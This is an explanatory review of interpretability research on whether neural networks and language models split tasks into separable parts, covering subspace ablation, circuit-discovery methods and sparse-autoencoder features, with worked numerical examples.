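An experimenter who ablated only neurons would conclude that the softplus networks are modular and the tanh networks are not. A rotation changes the conclusion about the tanh networks. This is good support for the hypothesis of Driscoll and colleagues, because it shows that one can damage either task in a tanh network and largely spare the other.

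The tanh score rose from zero to 0.08 when Saha and colleagues searched for a better assignment of neurons instead of relying on selectivity. Their search is approximate because gradient descent can't move smoothly from one reordering to another. It uses blends of reorderings and rounds the result to the nearest real one, so it could miss a better set of neurons. Imperfect searching or scoring also explains the small drop from 0.73 to 0.70 for softplus, since every rotation is available at the linear level too.

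The linear scores are also the best across all the block sizes and condition limits that the researchers tried. Every 100 rounds of training, they computed a rough version of the damage score and kept the best Q so far, so the procedure selected for damage to some extent. They measured the final scores on new trials. This selection could explain part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.47, but it is unlikely to account for the entire 0.47.

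Tanh and softplus networks differ by more than a rotation of their axes. If that were the only difference, some rotation would recover a score of about 0.73, but the best one found gave 0.37. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* also found that tanh networks process inputs differently. In networks with two other activation functions, weak inputs moved the activity only slightly and strong inputs moved it a lot, while in tanh networks weak and strong inputs had more similar effects. So the activation function seems to change how separate the tasks are, as well as the directions in which they are separate.

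### Style and content, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues also applied the three levels to larger models that classify images or predict text. These models don't have two tasks with right answers to train on, so they used pairs of inputs that share only one property. They redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. Training then pulled together different scenes in the same style within the style block, and different versions of the same scene within the content block.

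The test used 10,000 new images, made by combining each of 100 scenes with each of 100 styles, so every image had 99 others with the same scene and 99 with the same style. For each image, the researchers found its 99 nearest neighbors in each block. Their style selectivity ratio is the share of same-style neighbors in the style block divided by the share in the content block. A ratio of 1 means that the two shares are equal, so style is not localized in either block.

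For language, one block had to match sentences by meaning and the other by grammatical template. A sentence about whales breathing through blowholes, for example, shares its template with one about soldiers marching through mud. The table has the results for Swin-Base, an image transformer, and Pythia 410M, a small language model. The last two columns contain the reported scores for the single nearest neighbor, converted into the same kind of ratio.

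| Level | Style | Content | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Linear | 16.1 | 5.3 | 16.0 | 2.9 |

Sorting the neurons into two sets barely separates style from content. A rotation separates them much better, and stretching roughly doubles both ratios again. In Pythia 410M, stretching helped with syntax but not with meaning. It did help with meaning in GPT-2 XL, a language model nearly four times as large, raising the ratio from 1.9 to 4.7.

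Most of the other image models followed the same pattern, but the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, did not. Their style ratios were at most about 1.25 even with a linear map. Either these models store style in a form that no linear map can isolate, or the search failed to find the right map.

All of this is weaker evidence than the results for recurrent networks, because it comes from looking up neighbors rather than from damaging the network. Every experiment that disrupts a running network, including those in the appendix, uses recurrent networks, even though the abstract says that content and style, and syntax and semantics, dissociate "under subspace ablation." In their discussion, Saha and colleagues list removing the content block as a next step, to see whether the model gets worse at recognizing objects but can still judge textures.

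The motion and color networks show why the difference matters. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and another for color. Each direction accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in its signal, and the two were almost exactly at right angles. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, even though this looks like excellent evidence for two modules by the standards of selectivity. The necessary information was spread over more dimensions, which the 15-dimensional blocks captured.

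The groups found among single neurons also depend on how the neurons are compared. Lange et al., in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, grouped neurons in two ways, by the information that reaches them from the input and by their influence on the output. Methods of the same type usually agreed on the groups, but the two types agreed little with each other. For example, an image classifier might represent painting style without style affecting its answers. Nearest neighbors would then reveal a clear style block, even though that block played no part in the classification.

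The style block was better at predicting fMRI responses in early visual areas, and the content block was better for areas involved in recognizing objects. The brain data weren't used to find Q, so the blocks probably capture a real distinction. But these results only concern the information in each block, and they don't show whether the model could lose one block and keep the ability associated with the other.

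### Could the map have created the separation?

A skeptic could object that the separation comes from the map Q, not from the network. This objection is well founded for the unrestricted nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues studied. Limiting Q to linear maps avoids that case but doesn't by itself answer the objection.

Saha and colleagues tried random maps and shuffled targets on the motion and color networks, and the results rule out the simplest ways their method could have produced the separation by itself. For Swin-Base, they also shuffled the style and content labels before training, and the ratios stayed close to 1. With the real labels, the separation in Swin-Base held across many block sizes, as long as neither block took up more than about 40% of the dimensions.

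These controls are easier to pass than they seem. Shuffling destroys any connection between the activity and the labels, so the fitted block contains no useful signal and removing it is unlikely to hurt anything. The controls rule out overfitting to noise, but they barely test whether a map could make two real signals look separate when the network uses them together.

*Parasite Features (2026)* explains how a map might do that. A language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number could also have a neuron that records the subject's gender but influences nothing. With made-up numbers, that neuron is 3 or −3 depending on gender, and a separate direction is 1 for singular and −1 for plural. A map can treat the diagonal between them as one feature. If a singular sentence has the activity (3, 1), replacing its value along the diagonal with the value from (−3, 1), a sentence that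 differs only in gender, gives (0, −2) and makes the verb plural. Gender then seems to control the verb, although the neuron that records it has no effect.

A similar method could produce a false double dissociation. Suppose that tasks A and B both give their answers, 1 or −1, through the same direction, and that each task leaves a copy of its answer, scaled to 3 or −3, in an inert neuron that is silent during the other task. A linear map with a condition number of only about 3.7 can define block A so that setting it to zero subtracts A's copy from the shared direction. An answer of 1 becomes 1 − 3 = −2, so task A always goes wrong. Task B is unaffected because A's neuron is at zero during that task. The same map defines block B so that setting it to zero breaks task B and leaves task A unchanged. The index would be at its maximum even though the two tasks share all of their working parts.

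The best evidence that this didn't happen comes from pairs of tasks that share a step. Saha and colleagues paired DM1 with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli, and with another that adds distracting stimuli to ignore. These pairs use real answers and real activity, and the network receives a different cue for each task, so it could easily leave task-specific traces. If such traces were enough to separate two tasks, these pairs should have separated as well. Their highest scores, across all block sizes and condition limits, were 0.05 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh.

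This makes it hard to dismiss the score of 0.47 for Anti and DM1 as a product of the method. The method still needs to be tested on a network that does two unrelated tasks with entangled machinery. The pairs above don't provide that test, because their tasks overlap by design. An experimenter could build such a network by hand and check that the method reports no separation. The results for image and language models are more open to doubt, because an inert signal alone can produce good nearest neighbors.

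### Tasks or steps?

The pairs that failed also raise doubts about using whole tasks to look for modules. DM1 and its delayed version both require comparing two stimuli, so damage to that ability would affect both tasks. A network with one module for comparing and another for remembering would still fail the test.

Driscoll and colleagues found that recurrent networks reuse parts in this way. They call these parts dynamical motifs, which are patterns of activity that each carry out one step, such as holding a direction in memory. In a softplus network, silencing one cluster of neurons hurt only the tasks with a delayed response. Silencing another mainly hurt tasks that required a response in the opposite direction.

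The motifs also helped networks learn a new task. The researchers trained networks on one task with an opposite response and another with a memory period, then froze everything except the input that signals a new task. These networks learned a task combining both steps about as quickly as networks that had practiced all 14 other tasks, while networks that had never practiced opposite responses learned it slowly or not at all.

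Tasks can also share subspaces of neural activity. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* trained 20 recurrent networks on five kinds of choice. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces, while the fifth, which relied more on working memory, used one nearly at right angles to the others. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) found that the same subspaces carried information across three related tasks in monkeys. Both findings describe the geometry of activity, not the effects of damage.

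They do suggest that a low double dissociation index for two tasks can have two causes. The tasks may be too entangled to separate, or they may use the same well-separated steps. Distinguishing these cases would require a split into several blocks, one per step, but Saha and colleagues have so far tested only two functions at a time.

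## Do different tasks use different parts of a language model?

Saha and colleagues started with two functions and searched for the best way to separate them. Researchers who study language models usually find the units that matter for each of several tasks, then check whether the tasks depend on the same ones. Li and Subramani did this on five models, first with components as the units and then with neurons, and judged the resulting sets of units, called circuits, by their consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur across examples of a task. It is specific if ablating it harms performance on its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does.

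To explain how a model adds numbers, a circuit must be both consistent across sums and specific to addition. An inconsistent circuit describes only a few sums, and an unspecific one may show only what the model needs for any task.

Two of the six tasks were adding two-digit numbers and evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)." In a third, indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes sentences like "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the keys to," where the right answer is "Anna." The other three were multiple-choice tests, one about the colors of objects in a short passage and two about school science (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without training to follow instructions, and Qwen3-4B.

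### How to score every unit at once

Ablating units one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each unit and each example, which is impractical with 350,000 neurons. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all the units at once. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly.

Both of Li and Subramani's methods compare a clean input with a corrupted one that has a different answer. For addition, the corrupted input is another sum in the same format. For the science questions, it is the same question with the answer options in a different order.

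The first method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It gives each unit the score

score = (a′ − a) · (average gradient of L)

where a is the unit's activation on the clean input, a′ is its activation on the corrupted input, and L is the log-probability of the right answer. The average covers several points, five in this study, on a straight line between the two inputs.

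A toy example shows why averaging helps. Suppose L rises one-for-one with a unit's activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and the activation is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Swapping in the corrupted activation lowers L by 1, but a method that used only the gradient at the clean input would give the unit a score of zero, because L is flat there. If the activation changes steadily along the line, the five points have activations of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4 and the score is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true effect of −1.

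The second method, relevance patching (RelP), keeps the product but calculates the gradient differently. It treats attention patterns as fixed and replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the ratio of the function's output to its input. Llama's MLP blocks use the SiLU function, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose slope is zero at about −1.28. An ordinary gradient would therefore miss a neuron with that input, while RelP uses a ratio of 0.22.

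For each example, Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of units. The task's circuit consists of the units kept for at least half of the examples. "Reuse" is the average share of an example's top units that belong to this circuit.

They measured necessity by setting the circuit's units to zero and comparing the damage with that from a matched random set:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

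Specificity here is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average loss from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits.

### Consistent components and specific neurons

The table gives median reuse, average necessity and the average specificity gap in percentage points of accuracy. The last column gives the results of the specificity test when each unit is held at its average value instead of zero.

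| Unit | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Component | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neuron | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neuron | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Different examples of a task rely on mostly the same components, but so do different tasks. Few neurons recur across examples of a task, but those that do recur matter much more for that task than for others. Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is special about a task and that neurons are too fine to describe the task as a whole.

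The contrast holds for both attribution methods and both kinds of ablation, so it's a solid result about these circuits. It is less clear how much of the contrast reflects how the models work.

The high consistency measured in Gemma-2-2B is hardly evidence of anything, because selecting components at random would also give high consistency. If EAP-IG picked its usual 22 MLP blocks and 2 heads at random, each of the model's 26 MLP blocks would appear in about 85% of the examples. All 26 would enter the common circuit, and reuse would be 22/24, or 92%. The measured values range from 91% to 100%.

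Llama-3.2-3B is a better case. For a typical example, about 20 of the 28 MLP blocks and 50 of the 672 heads are selected. If these were picked at random, reuse would be only about 29%, and the common circuit would contain no heads. In fact, heads make up at least half of every task's circuit. If neurons were picked at random, reuse would be zero, so even 3.9% means that some neurons recur.

The specificity gap has a similar problem, because the two ablations remove very different amounts of the model. Deleting 22 MLP blocks from Gemma-2-2B removes about 200,000 neurons, while the average neuron circuit in this model has 2,242. Removing that many neurons may leave accuracy so low that two circuits look equally harmful to delete, even if they do separate jobs.

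Some of the other results fit this explanation. RelP selects at most about half as many MLP blocks in the Gemma models, where the component circuits have a gap of about 13 points. In the other three models, the gap under RelP is close to zero. Neuron circuits also become less specific as they grow. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%, the gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. However, most component circuits still looked unspecific when they kept only the top 5% of components, though in Gemma-2-2B even those circuits contain about 11 whole MLP blocks. A comparison that removed equal numbers of neurons in both cases would be more convincing.

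### Addition, names and features

Addition is the main exception when the units are components. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into the components that both tasks used and those that only one used, counting only components that appeared in every example. For most tasks, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing the components exclusive to a task hurt other tasks about as much as that task, or more. But removing the components exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. This suggests that components can be specific to a task, at least when the task is as unusual as arithmetic.

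IOI is the exception in the neuron results, because ablating its circuit left its accuracy unchanged. One reason may be that attention heads do much of the computation for this task, and the neuron analysis excludes them.

A further test on Gemma-2-2B suggests another reason. The units were dictionary features of the residual stream, from published sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer. Removing the 256 features that most IOI examples had in common did no harm, but when each example's own top features were removed, which differed between sentences, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani infer that the common features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name vary between examples.

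Across all six tasks, features behaved much like neurons. Their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and addition accounted for most of the difference. Removing a task's own features reduced its accuracy more than removing another task's features did. The difference was 28.3% of the task's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth as large as the neuron circuits. But the autoencoders failed to capture up to 53% of the variation in a layer's activity, and the experiment did not alter that part.

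### What every task needs

In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appear in every task's circuit. One head directs 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. Another puts much of its attention on the tokens that matter for the current task, with 34% on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in IOI sentences. These heads seem to be general-purpose, but the evidence comes from only 16 prompts per task, and nobody has examined what the 14 MLP blocks do.

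A follow-up on the small model OLMo-2-1B also suggests that a model can reuse the same units across examples of a task because those units serve general purposes. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training and then fell, while performance on most of the tasks stayed around chance until near the end. Units can evidently recur across examples of a task that the model can't do yet.

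Single neurons can be general-purpose too. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that were among the most active on all four of their prompts, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They use "neuron" for any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found 90 such neurons, or 0.0072% of the total. Switching them off reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks, while switching off 90 random neurons had little effect. Holding the 90 they had identified at their average values was just as destructive as switching them off.

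This is compatible with Li and Subramani's result because the two methods measure different things. EAP-IG and RelP multiply by the difference between a unit's clean and corrupted activations, so a neuron that is equally active on both inputs scores zero. The neurons that Ji and colleagues found are strongly and steadily active on all kinds of text, so an attribution method can easily miss them. Part of the specificity of neuron circuits may therefore come from using methods that favor neurons whose activity differs between two inputs.

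### Sharing parts and doing each other's tasks

The human language network responds to many aspects of language but little to arithmetic or logic. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tests whether language models have a similar division. It compares formal tasks, which require getting the form of language right, with functional tasks, which require using language to reason or recall facts.

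The five formal tasks included making verbs agree with their subjects and forming the plural of made-up words such as "trult." The five functional tasks included IOI, naming a country's capital, and tracking which box contains which object. The five models had 2 to 8 billion parameters.

Their main unit was the edge between two components. They ranked edges with EAP-IG and took the smallest set that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The score for this is faithfulness:

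F = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_full − m_corrupted)

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and m_circuit is the value of m when every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted input. If the full model scores 10, the fully corrupted model scores −2 and the circuit scores 8, then F is 10/12, or 0.83.

If formal tasks shared a language network, their circuits should overlap a lot with one another and little with the functional ones. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between a formal and a functional one, and 0.11 across all pairs of tasks. Since the average circuits contained only 0.7% to 3% of the edges, these overlaps are mostly well above chance, but they give little sign of a language network. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country.

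Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks, a test they call cross-task faithfulness. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions between formal and functional tasks. When they grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group, separate from the functional ones.

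Two circuits can share few edges and still do each other's tasks, because overlap counts every edge equally and some edges matter more than others. If three of a circuit's hundred edges account for most of its effect, another circuit that contains those three may do the first circuit's task well. But a circuit that has 99 of the hundred edges may fail completely if the missing one is the only route to the output.

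The evidence for a formal group is limited. A score of 0.11 means that one formal task's circuit typically recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another, far less than we would expect if the tasks shared a module. The score also rises when a circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer, so it doesn't strictly measure how much of the mechanism two tasks share.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison with nodes (heads and MLP blocks) and with neurons. They define a neuron as one coordinate of a component's output, whereas Li and Subramani use the word for a hidden value inside an MLP block. With both nodes and neurons, overlap again showed no formal group, while cross-task faithfulness again showed one, more clearly than it had with edges. The two measures therefore gave different results, but each gave roughly the same result with all three units.

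Node circuits overlapped little in Hanna and colleagues' study but a lot in Li and Subramani's. The share of MLP blocks in the circuits could explain much of the difference. Hanna and colleagues found an "MLP backbone" in their edge circuits, meaning every MLP block was part of every task's circuit. But their node circuits contained about a quarter of all nodes. In a model like Llama-3 8B, which has 32 MLP blocks and 1,024 heads, a circuit of that size consists mostly of heads. Two such circuits could share all 32 MLP blocks and no heads and still have an overlap of only about 0.06. Li and Subramani's circuits were smaller and had a much larger share of MLP blocks.

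### The method matters as much as the task

Li and Subramani also compared the circuits that their two attribution methods found for the same task. At the component level, these circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The overlap between two circuits is therefore a better sign of whether the same method found them than of whether they belong to the same task.

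Much of this comes from the kinds of component each method tends to select. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits, while RelP selects many more attention heads. The methods also evaluate their gradients at different inputs. RelP uses only the corrupted input and estimates what would restore the right answer, while EAP-IG averages gradients along the path between the corrupted and clean inputs.

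It is hard to say how much of the disagreement between methods is noise. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, reports that gradient-based methods give highly stable circuits when researchers resample the data. But in a statistical study, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that attribution scores vary a lot between inputs. Both findings could be right if averaging over many examples removes most of the variation. In that case, each method would reliably return its own circuit, and more data wouldn't make the methods agree.

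Comparing how well the circuits perform doesn't settle which method is better. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that removes edges one by one as long as the output barely changes, on a task where the model has to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. In the larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2% to 15%. But Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG circuits recovered 85% of performance with a few percent of the edges, and a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on a standard benchmark for circuit methods.

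The studies used different tasks and different definitions of performance. Hanna and colleagues measured whether the circuit preferred the right answer to a wrong one, which is an easier test than whether it ranked the right answer above every other word. Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders (2024) had already warned that faithfulness scores are fragile. The score can depend on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model, and a circuit with a good average score can still fail completely on some inputs.

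The unit used to test a circuit can also change how well it scores. Some studies find a circuit made of edges but then test it by keeping every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit. The circuit can then seem to work because of connections that aren't in it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that testing this way raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen edges.

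### Does a shared part mean a shared algorithm?

Some researchers see overlap between circuits as a sign that models reuse their abilities. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024) found that in GPT-2 Medium, the circuit for IOI shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for Colored Objects. In that task, the model sees a list of objects with their colors and has to give the color of one. Both tasks require picking one item out of several, so it makes sense that a model would solve them similarly. Philipp Mondorf, Sondre Wold and Barbara Plank (2025) found that similar operations for editing strings of symbols had overlapping circuits, and that combining circuits could produce more complex operations.

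Li and Subramani object that overlap alone doesn't show that two tasks share an algorithm. Addition and the science questions also have overlapping component circuits, though a model presumably doesn't use addition to answer a question about photosynthesis. The shared components may be ones that every task needs.

This objection is strongest for MLP blocks. Only three attention heads belonged to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, so general-purpose heads alone probably don't account for the 78% overlap in GPT-2 Medium, although nobody has run the same six tasks on that model. Hanna and colleagues' results also suggest that related tasks share more than a common core. The circuits for IOI, Colored Objects and tracking objects in boxes had an average overlap of 0.27, compared with a median of 0.11 for all pairs. Removing the edges that all circuits shared lowered that median only to 0.10.

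Other studies have found that different tasks often use different heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) looked at heads that represent which task a prompt calls for. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or used another prompting style, but unrelated tasks often used different heads. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that, in two Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters, the most important heads and neurons overlap little between six kinds of instruction. Heads may therefore specialize more than whole MLP blocks do, and treating the two as one class of unit may hide this difference.

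Mondorf and colleagues' compositions are better evidence of a shared algorithm than overlap is, because a part that can be recombined has to do something useful in its new setting. Another approach is to examine what a shared head does in each task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models a list of the arrows between three points, A, B and C. Using the same list, they instructed the models to determine either whether there was a path from A through B to C or whether an arrow led directly from A to C. Any change inside the model therefore had to come from the instruction.

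Researchers slightly changed the output of one head and measured how later parts of the model responded. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, switching from the path question to the direct-arrow question more than doubled that head's influence on another head, from 0.011 to 0.024 on their scale, but reduced its influence on a later point in the residual stream from 0.045 to 0.035.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the written instruction the same and changed the models' early activations instead. This made Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answer a question about one arrow as if it were about another. The same heads now responded to the other arrow, and their effects on later heads changed too. Accounting for these changed effects reduced the error in predicting a later head's response by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

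These heads don't fit either side of the dispute very well. Their work is specific to the task, but it changes with the context. An overlap score would count them as fully shared, and an ablation would show that both tasks need them, but neither would reveal that their role had changed.

### One circuit for each prompt

Every comparison so far depends on the assumption that a task has a single circuit. The IOI features that differed from sentence to sentence are a reason to doubt it.

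Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, then used a standard search to find one circuit for the mixture. The circuit they found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. So a single circuit can combine two mechanisms and still score well on both, and high faithfulness doesn't show that a task uses only one mechanism.

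They then compared variants of the same task, such as IOI sentences with two people and with three. In 43 of 136 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit transferred, and in 7 neither did. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Overlap between circuits predicted transfer poorly, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one way, and 0.45 for neither.

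Going further, one can trace a separate circuit for every prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, did this by working out why each attention head attends where it does. Before normalization, the attention that a head at one token pays to another is

score = xᵀ Ω y

where x and y are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix that belongs to the head. A standard decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, each of which acts as a separate channel. The vectors x and y are also sums of the outputs of earlier components. Each combination of an earlier component and a channel is therefore a possible "signal" to the head. The method ranks these signals and removes the strongest ones until the head no longer attends to that token. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit, and the search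 continues backward from the components that sent them.

The circuit now describes one prompt instead of a task, and its edges show which directions carry the information as well as which components are connected.

In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for IOI sentences formed two clusters, depending on whether the name of the person receiving the object came first or second in the opening pair. But in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the clusters followed the wording of the sentence. Both GPT-2 clusters used a head that copies the right name to the output, but this head received very different signals in each. When the recipient's name came second, several earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. The copying head relied on more general cues about sentence structure when the name came first.

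Translations of the same sentences gave a similar result. A multilingual model used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between them depended on the language. Comparing components alone would suggest one mechanism for all four languages and miss these language-specific signals. The descriptions of what the signals mean are more tentative, because they come from another language model and only 31% to 63% of the signals passed the researchers' test for interpretability.

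Different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms, though. Bayat Makou and colleagues had models copy words at four levels of frequency and found structurally different circuits for each level. But the circuits worked about equally well at every level. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches at the same frequency also gave different circuits, apparently because a model contains many sets of edges that can perform the task, and small differences in the data determine which one the search returns. The researchers call this "phantom specialization." Their tests did detect a real difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules.

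The same could be true of some prompt-specific circuits. Franco and colleagues compared the structure of their circuits but didn't test whether the signals from one cluster would work in the other. The clusters follow the order of the names too closely to be random noise. A transfer test would show whether the model needs both mechanisms or could use either one. Rai and colleagues did run transfer tests, so their 7 pairs that failed in both directions are stronger evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. The 86 pairs that failed in only one direction are ambiguous, because one variant may need everything the other needs and something more.

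Phantom specialization is also a reason to interpret the low reuse of neurons cautiously. If many sets of neurons can do the same job, different examples may yield different sets even though the model processes them the same way. Phantom specialization doesn't explain the specificity of neuron circuits as easily, because that result comes from damaging the model rather than comparing lists of units.

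## Do learned dictionary features settle the choice of unit?

In Li and Subramani's tests, dictionary features behaved much like neurons, although the feature circuits were about a tenth as large. In practice, the features also depend on the settings of the algorithm that learns them. Many researchers have hoped that such an algorithm would identify the right unit. It would do so if the model builds its activity from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time, and the algorithm recovers that list.

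### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Given an activation vector h, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns h into a longer list z, with one number per feature, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by z, to get an approximation of h. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

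loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + αR(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. R is a sparsity penalty, such as the sum of the numbers in z, and α sets its weight. TopK versions instead keep only the k largest numbers in z.

The training procedure doesn't need a list of concepts to look for, but the researcher decides how many features the dictionary has and how many can be active at once.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. Its features therefore approximate a computation, while an SAE's features only describe the activity at one point. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks.

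Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits from SAE features because a typical head or neuron responds to several unrelated things, so a list of the important heads and neurons explains little. Features are usually easier to interpret. One of their main tests was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "the parents." On this task, their feature circuits were much smaller than neuron circuits that performed equally well.

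### Bigger dictionaries have narrower features

Choosing the size of the dictionary means choosing a granularity. Suppose a layer represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday at 51 and Wednesday at 103. Four features that point right, up, left and down can reconstruct every day. Tuesday is 0.62 of "right" plus 0.78 of "up," and Wednesday is 0.22 of "left" plus 0.97 of "up."

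With seven features, each day can have its own. Both dictionaries reconstruct the days perfectly. But if the penalty is the sum of the numbers in z, the penalty for Tuesday is 1.40 with four features and 1 with seven. Training therefore favors the narrow features when the dictionary has enough features to fit them. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Splitting can change whether tasks look separate, even though the model stays the same. If one task needs only Tuesday and another only Wednesday, the first task's circuit in the small dictionary is "right" and "up", and the second's is "left" and "up". The circuits share one of three features, so their overlap is one third. In the large dictionary, their overlap is zero.

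Real dictionaries contain such features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B that specialize in particular days. When representing calendar years, most of their SAEs learned some features that track the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others that track the decade.

David Chanin and colleagues described a related problem called absorption. A feature that appears to mean "starts with S" may fail to activate on the word "short" because a feature specific to that word already represents its first letter. This happens because absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "short" activates two perpendicular directions, one for its first letter and one for the rest of its meaning, each with strength 1. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 2, while a single feature along the diagonal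 would reconstruct the same vector with a penalty of about 1.41.

Absorption can make a damage test misleading. Ablating the "starts with S" feature would leave the model's handling of "short" intact, even if the model handles the first letter of every word the same way. A researcher could easily conclude that the model has a separate mechanism for that word.

Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) argue that SAE features are not canonical units, which would form a unique and complete list of the smallest parts. Some features in a larger dictionary contain information that a smaller one missed, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Features in the larger dictionary can also be divided. When the researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for "scientist," "Germany" and "famous person."

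### A new seed gives a new dictionary

Two training runs with the same settings can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of z. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activity rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

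That conclusion may be too pessimistic about the features that matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

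The unstable features were less important than the stable ones. They fired less than half as often, mostly on surface patterns such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

Together, though, the unstable features span similar subspaces in every run, so they aren't just noise. For example, in a plane, three features 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point, and so can the same three features rotated by 60 degrees. Each rotated feature is 60 degrees from the nearest original, so by the 46-degree rule none of them has reappeared, even though both dictionaries cover the same plane.

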